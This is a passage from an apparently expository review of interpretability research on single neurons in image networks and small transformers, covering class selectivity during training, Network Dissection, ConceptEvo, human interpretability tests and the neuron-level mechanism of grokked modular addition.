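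They conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. "Not necessary" is slightly too strong for ResNet18, whose performance fell once selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Good performance can also include robustness to altered images. Meta AI reports that networks with lower selectivity were more robust to blur and noise but less robust to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

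### Did selectivity move to other directions?

The added term only measures individual units. A layer could satisfy it by spreading its response to cats over many units that each also respond to other classes. No unit would then have a high index, but a weighted sum of their responses could still distinguish cats from other classes. In that case, the experiment would show only that selectivity doesn't have to be in individual neurons.

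Leavitt and Morcos tested this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures the distance between two sets of activations and ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. If lowering selectivity had only rotated the activation space, a low-selectivity network would be no further from an ordinary network than from another low-selectivity network trained from a different seed. It was further from the ordinary network at every strength of the term they tested, except the weakest in ResNet18. So the term had done more than rotate the space, though this alone doesn't show that selective directions had disappeared.

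Their other test looked for such directions by searching each layer for the set of perpendicular axes with the highest mean selectivity. These axes were always more selective than the neurons, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty on selectivity grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. That exception is expected, because the output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations just before it. An accurate classifier must therefore have directions there that distinguish the classes, whether or not they line up with neurons.

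A unit could also lower its index without losing any information, by adding a constant to its activation. In the earlier example of a neuron that prefers cats, adding 10 to every activation reduces the index from 0.71 to 0.04, and the next layer can subtract the constant through its biases. In one of two further checks relevant to this possibility, Leavitt and Morcos took the images that activated each unit most strongly and calculated what share came from the most common class among them. Adding a constant doesn't change which images activate a unit most strongly, so this share should have stayed the same if units had only added constants, but it fell too.

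They also repeated the training with a measure that divides the difference between the two means by the spread of the activations, which a constant doesn't affect either. Again, lowering the measure did less harm than raising it, but this time lowering it didn't improve accuracy. The 2-point gain in ResNet18 may therefore depend on the index used, but the finding that networks can do without much selectivity holds for both measures.

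Selectivity seems to matter least in early layers. Lowering it in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Lowering it in the last three improved ResNet18 by at most half a point and made ResNet20 worse. Selective neurons still form in early layers during ordinary training, and the article for Meta AI left open why this happens if networks don't need them.

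### Selectivity rises and then falls

To address this question, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied how selectivity changes during training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. The layers of a ResNet-50 form four consecutive groups, called modules.

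Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Copies of the network saved within that epoch showed the rise after 2,000 batches of 128 images, or about a fifth of the training set. In the first three modules, selectivity then dropped quickly over three to five epochs before slowly levelling off. It stayed high in the last module. The selectivity index settled at between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two modules, about 0.4 in the third and about 0.7 in the last.

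Ranadive and colleagues then ran ablations at different points in training. In each module, they deleted more and more units, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with what happened when they deleted units in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to run from 0 to 100, since a network that has barely started training has less accuracy to lose. In the first and third modules, deleting selective units did the most damage in the early epochs and less later on. The trend was less clear in the second module. Random deletions did about the same amount of damage throughout training.

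However, deleting random neurons in these three modules did more damage than deleting selective ones at every epoch. Selective neurons were therefore more important early in training than later, but never the most important neurons in those modules. In the last module, deleting selective neurons did more damage than deleting random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons first appear because the network is almost linear early in training, when its nonlinearities have little effect. A neuron in an early layer that responds slightly more to one class could then contribute almost directly to that class's score, with the skip connections carrying its signal forward. Later training would replace this crude shortcut with something better.

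They support this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. In six networks, the similarity between the first module and the last was high for the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. This fits a nearly linear network but doesn't prove that the network is nearly linear. If each module at first adds only a little to what the skip connections carry, early and late layers will look alike even if the additions are nonlinear. Ranadive and colleagues present the shortcut explanation as speculation.

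### Suppressing selectivity at different times

The main experiment varied when the penalty on selectivity started. Ranadive and colleagues applied it with α set to −20 to the first three modules, leaving out the last because it clearly uses selective neurons. Networks penalized from epoch 0 had lower training and validation accuracy throughout. Networks penalized from epoch 5 did almost as well as ordinary ones, even though the penalty was just as strong and clearly reduced their selectivity. Starting at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 also made little difference. Suppression must therefore disrupt something that happens mostly in the first epoch.

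Only strong suppression was harmful. With α = −1, it didn't matter whether the penalty started at epoch 0, at epoch 5 or not at all. Starting at epoch 0 was worse with α = −5 and much worse with −10 or −20. This agrees with the earlier results, in which mild suppression from the start was harmless or even helpful. It also suggests that some of the damage Leavitt and Morcos saw at high strengths came from the first epoch, though their penalty also covered the last layers.

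Networks did much worse when Ranadive and colleagues rewarded selectivity in the first three modules for four epochs, with α at 10 or 20. Smaller rewards across all four modules were also harmful, whether they lasted four epochs or only the first. Both suppressing and rewarding selectivity made the networks predict a few classes too often early in training. This may be surprising for suppression, since it weakens neurons' preferences for particular classes.

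A network trained with the penalty throughout, starting at epoch 0, had not caught up after 60 epochs. A network penalized for only the first four epochs regained its lost accuracy by epoch 20.

### A leftover or a temporary aid?

These results suggest that selective neurons in early and intermediate layers may temporarily help a network learn at the start of training, and that those in a finished network may be left over from early training and no longer do much. Ranadive and colleagues argue for both of these compatible claims, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

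Selectivity in these layers peaks early, deleting selective neurons does less harm as training goes on, and suppressing selectivity after the first epoch barely hurts performance. We would expect all of this if selectivity were left over from early training. But the selectivity curves are averages over whole modules, so they don't show whether the same neurons are selective at epoch 1 and epoch 90. Leavitt and Morcos found that nearly every unit in their networks changed its preferred class at least once during training. This fits the leftover explanation if most of the changes happen in the first epoch, but if they continue for long afterwards, some of the selectivity in a finished network must have formed later.

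The evidence that class selectivity is a temporary aid to learning comes from comparing networks penalized for selectivity from epoch 0 with those penalized from epoch 1. Strong suppression of selectivity from the start seems to prevent a network from learning well for as long as the suppression continues. This is a weaker claim than Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that early selectivity is critical to successful training, but it fits their recovery experiment better. Networks recovered when the penalty was removed after four epochs, which should have been too late if selectivity in the first epoch were indispensable. In earlier work that Ranadive and colleagues cite, by contrast, corrupted labels early in training impaired a network permanently.

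It is also uncertain whether the missing selectivity caused the harm. An untrained network that gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. If its mean selectivity were 0.3, a penalty with α = −20 would add 6 to the loss. Training would then begin with almost as much to gain from reducing selectivity as from classifying images, and a penalty that large might disrupt learning whatever property it targeted. However, the same penalty did no harm when it was introduced at epoch 1, when the cross-entropy was lower and the penalty was therefore relatively more important. Random initial weights may be easier to push in a bad direction. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help separate these explanations, but Ranadive and colleagues do not report such a test.

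Suppressing selectivity from epoch 0 also harmed the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, even though selectivity rose early only in their last two modules. Many other things change at the start of training. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) mentions, for example, that gradient descent soon changes the weights along only relatively few directions. Strong suppression could interfere with any of these changes, and Ranadive and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

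### What a finished network can hide

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case to argue that researchers should study how networks develop as well as describe them after training. They write that most interpretability researchers study what a finished model computes, not why those computations developed. Selective neurons once looked like a promising way to make networks understandable. In their account, Leavitt and Morcos showed that such neurons damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained them as a remnant of early training. Someone who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken this side effect for part of how it works.

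The general argument is sound, but this summary is too simple. Lowering selectivity improved accuracy in ResNet18 but not in the CIFAR-10 networks, so naturally formed selective neurons don't always hurt accuracy. The view that selective neurons are leftovers also doesn't fit the last module of ResNet-50, where they remained important. Deleting a selective neuron can still have an effect, as Zhou and colleagues found large losses on particular classes when they did so in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

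Biderman and colleagues also leave out the finding that suppressing selectivity from the start made training worse. Including it would have strengthened their argument, because only an experiment during training, not an examination of the finished network, could have revealed that selectivity might have helped early on.

They propose more broadly that a science of AI should let researchers predict the outcome of a training run, intervene during it, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Researchers can already intervene on selectivity, since changing α changes both selectivity and accuracy. But nobody predicted that selectivity would peak in the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues had thought it would most likely rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does.

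### Other kinds of selectivity

Neurons can be selective for properties other than class, and this can be more useful. Like the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied, some artificial neurons respond mainly to edges at a particular angle. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita in which deleting neurons highly selective for orientation reduced accuracy more than deleting less selective ones. They point out that an edge is a much less abstract property than a class. An edge detector can help the network recognise many classes, whereas an early neuron that favours one class is tied to that class before the network has done most of its processing.

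Orientation selectivity also develops differently. *IRIS* (2026) tracked it as an image transformer learned to match pictures with captions. The early layers were the most selective for orientation and became so very early in training. Early and middle layers ended up with more orientation-selective units than an untrained network has, while deep layers gradually lost theirs. The early layers have no short-lived peak like the one in ResNet-50, so the leftover reading doesn't fit them. It might fit the deep layers, but *IRIS* attributes the loss there to a shift towards representing what the picture shows.

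Whether selectivity helps can also depend on how much a single neuron can compute. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) studied networks that process sound, in which each neuron could take input from every frequency. A penalty on the size of the input weights drove most of them to zero, and each neuron's remaining inputs clustered in a limited band of frequencies. The networks generalised better as a result. Simple neurons benefited more from this selectivity than neurons capable of more complex computation, which could make up for its absence. The improvement is the reverse of what happened when Leavitt and Morcos raised class selectivity, though receiving only some frequencies is a very different kind of selectivity.

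### Networks trained without class labels

The explanation that Ranadive and colleagues propose doesn't directly apply to networks trained without labels, such as self-supervised networks, which learn from the images alone. These networks have no class scores, so an early neuron can't provide a shortcut to them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that self-supervision reduces selectivity without reducing performance. This supports the view that good networks don't need much class selectivity, but it doesn't show whether selectivity also peaks early in self-supervised networks.

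Evidence from larger models weakens the idea that all selective neurons are left over from early training. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared models of different sizes and separated neurons that have close counterparts in other models from those that don't. A vision-language model judged whether each neuron in the image models responded to one kind of thing. In larger models, the share of such neurons was higher among those with counterparts and lower among the rest. The pattern appeared in three families of image models and was consistent with results from language models. A remnant of early training doesn't obviously explain why selectivity would become more common in neurons that different models share. But comparing finished models can't show when these neurons became selective or whether the models needed them.

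Nobody has run a close equivalent of the ResNet-50 experiments on language models. The selectivity index doesn't transfer to them, and Ranadive and colleagues say that their findings may not either. The nearest parallels involve attention rather than neurons. Biderman and colleagues describe induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that help a model continue patterns from earlier in its text. These form abruptly early in training, at about the time the model gets better at learning from examples in its input. Later work found that once a model has memorised a task in its weights, it relies less on induction heads for that task, as one would expect of a temporary aid.

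In another experiment that Biderman and colleagues cite, researchers changed when a language model developed internal representations of sentence structure and confirmed that this development caused a later jump in the model's grammatical ability. As in the work on selectivity, they established what the representations did for learning by interfering with them during training. Studies that follow neurons through a language model's training can show when their functions appear, but they would need a similar intervention to show whether the model had to develop them.

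## What do single neurons show about the concepts an image network has learned?

Class selectivity can miss neurons that respond to something several classes share, such as wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared neurons with a long list of labelled visual concepts, most of which the networks had never been trained to classify.

### Matching neurons to concepts

The method needs pictures in which someone has marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. For each neuron (here, a channel of a convolutional layer), the procedure has four steps.

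1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position of its map.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry the concept's label.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

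IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels, so the neuron's marked regions cover about 5,000. Lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and 1,000 of these lie in the marked regions. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 12,000, or about 0.083, which is about twice the cut-off. Regions scattered at random would have covered only about 40 lamp pixels, so chance doesn't explain the match. But 80% of the area where the neuron fires most strongly is outside the lamps. Some of this is because enlarging a coarse map blurs the edges of the regions, but the neuron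 may also respond to something else, since a "detector" in this sense can still be polysemantic.

The cut-off can also exclude very common concepts. If walls cover 200,000 of the million pixels, a neuron that fires only on walls can score at most 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025, which is below the cut-off.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters had agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 neurons. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions. The automatic labels did poorly there because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects and parts became more common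 later. Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar trend in VGG16, where the pictures that most strongly activated a neuron came from fewer classes in deeper layers.

### Rotating a layer

A match between a neuron and a concept would mean little if every direction in the activation space matched some concept equally well. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random combinations of neurons were as meaningful as single ones. To test this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a weighted sum of all 256 neurons, and dissected the new axes as if they were neurons. The full rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less.

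The rotation destroys no information, because if the next layer first rotates the activations back, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. (The earlier argument that the next layer can't make up for a rotation was about rotations before the nonlinearity, but this one acts on the layer's output.) Networks can also learn from rotated activations. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) froze AlexNet's lower layers, then reset and retrained the top ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the usual activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

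So accuracy doesn't require concepts to line up with single neurons, but in AlexNet many do. This fits the earlier finding that deleting a neuron harms the worst-affected class more than deleting a random direction does.

The rotation test shows that neurons are better than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline, and other axes may be better than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand.

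### Object detectors without object labels

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined dissection, which measures tuning, with ablation to find out what the detectors do. They studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a segmentation network to mark where objects appear, instead of relying on hand-labelled pictures, and raised the share of positions above the threshold from 0.5% to 1%. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

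None of the training labels named an object, but one neuron responded to aeroplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. Bau and colleagues then tested this neuron on photographs from ImageNet, which the network had never seen. By checking whether the neuron's peak activation exceeded a fixed value, they could tell aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognising aeroplanes would have helped the network with its task, since the scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway".

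To test the neurons' effect, Bau and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four neurons whose removal did the most damage were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the neurons on training pictures and then removed them in groups, testing on new pictures:

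| Neurons removed from the last convolutional layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across the 365 scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. A small group of neurons in this layer was therefore nearly enough to recognise one kind of scene, and the network could hardly recognise that scene without them.

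Neurons that were important to many scenes matched concepts more closely than those important to one scene or none. This supports Morcos and colleagues' caution that a neuron can be easy to interpret without being selective for one class.

The labels alone are modest evidence, because it is easy to see afterwards why snow and mountains should matter for ski resorts. A further test used adversarial attacks, which change a picture too slightly for people to notice but make the network misclassify it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activations fell in the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the detectors for beds, heads and sofas in parts of the picture that contained none of these. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the neurons that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class and the false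 one.

### Switching objects on and off

Bau and colleagues also dissected generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. A GAN's neurons are active before the picture exists, so a "tree neuron" can only help draw trees, not detect them. This makes its effect directly visible in the picture.

In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, removing the 20 neurons that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, measured over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree disappeared, the picture showed the walls and windows behind it. Apparently the network had computed more of the building than was visible in the original picture. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also help draw trees. In a second GAN, trained on kitchens, the activation of one window neuron predicted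 with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Many pictures had windows even when that neuron was inactive, so other neurons must help draw windows too.

Forcing neurons on can add objects to an image. Bau and colleagues set 20 door neurons to high values at one location. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the wall, most easily where there had been a window. In the sky or on a tree, it produced almost nothing. The effect of these neurons therefore depends on what other neurons are doing, and they draw a door only in some surroundings. The control was still reliable enough for the group to build a program in which users paint trees or domes into a picture by switching on the matching neurons.

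### When detectors appear

Bau and colleagues dissected a layer of an AlexNet at checkpoints during its training on 2.4 million scene photographs. Object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, or slightly more than one pass through the data. The layer didn't go through an earlier stage of detecting textures or materials.

Zhou and colleagues followed six neurons during training and found that individual neurons did change. One already responded to snowy mountains after 2,446 steps. Two others first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. Cars and aeroplanes often stand on tarmac, so these neurons may have responded first to the surroundings and later to the object.

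Some neurons also changed concepts when the researchers retrained a network on a new task. After they retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures, and a neuron for white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. For all but 8 of the 117 neurons that changed, the old and new concepts had something visible in common, most often shape or texture. Training seems to favor reusing what a neuron already responds to.

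The training task influences which detectors form. Networks trained without labels developed many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its activation space more easily during training, which would have much the same result as their rotation test.

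### Placing neurons from different epochs in one space

Dissection can track a neuron only in terms of concepts that someone has labelled. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConceptEvo, which compares neurons by the images that activate them and needs no list of concepts. It places every neuron, from any epoch or network, in one shared space where neurons that respond to similar images lie close together.

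ConceptEvo starts from one fully trained network and collects the ten pictures that activate each neuron most strongly. Each neuron n gets a vector vₙ of 30 numbers, random at first. Gradient descent then pulls together neurons that share a picture and pushes apart neurons paired at random. For neurons n and m that share a picture, the loss contains the term

−log σ(vₙ · vₘ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the loss falls as the two vectors align. For a randomly chosen neuron r, the term is −log(1 − σ(vₙ · vᵣ)), which has the opposite effect.

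ConceptEvo then uses the pictures to place neurons from other epochs or networks in the same space. It gives each picture a vector too, chosen so that the average over a neuron's top pictures is close to that neuron's own vector. To place a new neuron, it averages the vectors of the neuron's ten top pictures. If six of them show dogs and four show wheels, the neuron is placed between the dog neurons and the wheel neurons. The position of such a polysemantic neuron can mislead, because other neurons in that region may have nothing to do with dogs or wheels.

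Park and colleagues tested the space on 260 people. Each task showed sample pictures for six neurons, usually five that ConceptEvo had grouped together and one chosen at random, and participants picked the neurons they thought belonged together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 for neurons from one network and 0.86 for neurons from different networks and epochs.

Some neurons became more specialised during training. One in InceptionV3 first responded to dark backgrounds, then to eye-like circles with a dark centre, and finally to heads with a dark eye. This helped the network recognise goldfinches. In VGG16, a neuron first responded to orange circles and later to hands, which were important for the class "bow tie". Over 70% of the bow-tie pictures show a person wearing one, so the network had learned to use the presence of a person as evidence of a bow tie.

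Park and colleagues estimate how much a neuron's change matters to a class by moving the earlier network's activations slightly in the direction of the change and checking whether the score for the class goes up. The importance is the share of the class's pictures for which the score goes up. The neuron that came to respond to hands had an importance of 0.92.

They then tested these estimates by undoing the changes. They ran the later network but gave some neurons their activations from the earlier epoch. In VGG16, for example, they put activations from epoch 21 into the network of epoch 207. Reverting neurons one by one would have taken too long, so they divided each layer's neurons into quarters by importance and reverted a quarter at a time, for 100 classes. Accuracy fell most when they reverted the most important quarter. Reverting a random quarter lowered accuracy less than reverting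 the second most important quarter and more than reverting the third. Reverting the least important quarter sometimes raised accuracy.

As with ablation, some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Comparing against a random quarter of the layer controls for much of this, so the ranking is probably meaningful. But because the test reverts a quarter of a layer at once, it can't show that the network needed any single neuron to specialise.

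ConceptEvo can also show that training is going wrong. When Park and colleagues trained VGG16 with steps five times too large, its neurons began to converge on a few simple concepts before accuracy reached zero. Nearly all the neurons in the last convolutional layer ended up responding mainly to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs of training didn't help. An InceptionV3 that kept more varied neurons through a similar collapse recovered. In networks that overfitted, neurons moved less through the shared space for the same gain in training accuracy, as one might expect if the networks were memorising pictures without learning new concepts.

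### Larger networks and clearer neurons

If a network represents more properties than it has neurons, a larger network might have room to give each property its own neuron. In early dissection results, deeper networks had detectors for more concepts, and so did an AlexNet with three times the usual number of neurons in its last convolutional layer. These results are consistent with that idea, but a layer with more neurons also has more chances to match a concept. Relative to the size of the layer, VGG had detectors for more concepts than the deeper ResNet.

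In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine pictures that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures activated it more. They collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million.

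Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved their accuracy. They did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. For every network, artificial pictures generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible helped participants less than real photographs did.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood these neurons, because the two new pictures came from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test in two of the networks with slightly less extreme pictures, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply, and with artificial reference pictures it was close to guessing. A neuron's top pictures, the usual basis for describing it, are therefore a poor guide to the rest of its activity.

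Testing every neuron of even one network this way would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new picture q to a set E of reference pictures. E₊ and E₋ are the pictures that activate the neuron strongly and weakly, and D(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋). The probability of a correct choice between a strongly activating picture q₊ and a weakly activating one q₋ is then

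p = σ(α [D(q₊) − D(q₋)])

where α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The score for a neuron is the average of p over 20 pairs.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results for single neurons, where noise in the human data limits any measure to about 0.82. In a new test with neurons from two networks, people found the highest-scoring neurons easier than randomly chosen ones and the lowest-scoring neurons harder, as the scores had predicted.

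This measure made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons, and the same relation appeared during training.

This seems to conflict with dissection and ConceptEvo, where detectors appear and neurons specialise as training goes on, but the methods measure different things. Dissection gives a layer a higher score for covering more named concepts, while the automated score averages over neurons and measures only whether each neuron's top pictures look alike. A neuron that responds to dark backgrounds is easy to match by eye, so it may score at least as well as the bird-head neuron it later becomes. A network could therefore gain object detectors during training while its average neuron became harder to interpret.

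### Newer tests on vision models

Most of the results so far are dated because they come largely from convolutional classifiers, while current vision systems mostly build on transformers trained on huge collections of images. Newer work has also found a flaw in the two-choice test.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test on two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with ones from the middle of the neuron's range. Participants should then have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the picture that resembled the weakly activating ones. In 2023, ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. Subtracting these new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with 27 points against 23. The automated score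 probably has the same problem, because D(q) also rises when a picture only looks unlike the weakly activating set.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which people have no second picture to rule out. In one, people click where they expect a unit to respond in a new picture, and in the other they describe the unit in words. The units tested were features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86, and four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. The pictures came from ImageNet and the features were those that mattered most for ImageNet classes, which may have favoured the ImageNet-trained model.

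Accuracy did not correlate significantly with interpretability across the study's six models, but six are too few to rule out the negative relation found across 835 models. Models whose features responded to small, well-defined regions were easier to interpret. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among single neurons and found none. People's confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task.

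Superposition may be one reason that tests on neurons show such small differences between networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned dictionaries in convolutional networks and reported that superposition affects some networks more than others, so testing only neurons can hide real differences.

Changes to training can make a model's features easier to interpret, but not all of them do. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* reports that a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human judgements of similarity was significantly more interpretable than the ordinary version. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained a vision transformer with an extra loss that encourages related neurons to lie near each other.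 The neurons responsible for a result became more concentrated, but they were no more likely to respond to only one thing.

*DUNE* (2026) describes how to split polysemantic neurons after training. The method could apply to neurons such as the well-known one in GoogLeNet that responds to both cars and cats. It groups pictures by which neurons in the previous layer drive the neuron on each picture. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several new units, one per group, so that their activations add up exactly to the original activation. The network's answers stay the same, and each new unit responds to a narrower range of pictures.

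## What do neurons reveal when learning comes late or stops?

A network usually improves on new examples as it improves on its training examples, at least until it starts to overfit. Researchers have used single neurons to study two exceptions. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early, gets most other examples wrong for a long time, and then quite suddenly learns to answer those too. In loss of plasticity, a network that trains for a long time on changing data gradually gets worse at learning anything new.

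### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer learns modular addition. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 112, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7.

There are 12,769 such pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 ReLU neurons. Each epoch was one step of gradient descent on all the training pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly. The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

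By then the network was using a general method based on angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Each number a then has a point on a circle at the angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a number moves its point round the circle exactly k times and back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself. To add two numbers, one adds their angles. The network has only the coordinates, but products of coordinates give the same result:

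cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then needs a score for every possible answer c, which it gets from a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights, so this last step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

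At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four networks trained from other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and mostly different ones.

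### One neuron, one frequency

Nanda and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and saw a regular wave pattern. The first neuron they show has a frequency of 42. At this frequency, adding 35 to a number moves its point on the circle by only 1/113 of a turn (plus 13 full turns), so the neuron responds almost identically to 3, 38 and 73. Someone who listed the pairs that activate the neuron most strongly, as researchers do with pictures, would probably see no pattern.

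For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a simple formula with a single frequency w explained more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's activation. The formula is a weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) and products of two of these. Replacing all 433 activations with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the formulas that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77%, so much of the neurons' remaining activity was noise for this task.

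The neurons' effects matched their tuning. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 changed the scores for the possible answers almost entirely in waves of frequency 14. In the image classifiers discussed earlier, tuning predicted a neuron's effect much less reliably.

### Why one neuron cannot give the answer

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such neurons combine. They trained a simpler network, with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible ones.

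For the mathematics, they replaced ReLU with squaring. This is a reasonable simplification, because the trained network still got every answer right when they made the same replacement in it. Suppose that a neuron's incoming weight for each number j is cos(wj + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. Its activation is then

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² = 2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

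The neuron has turned two separate waves into one that depends on the sum a + b. He and colleagues found that the outgoing weights of trained neurons have twice the phase of the incoming ones, so the weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). Multiplying the activation by this weight gives the neuron's contribution to the score for c:

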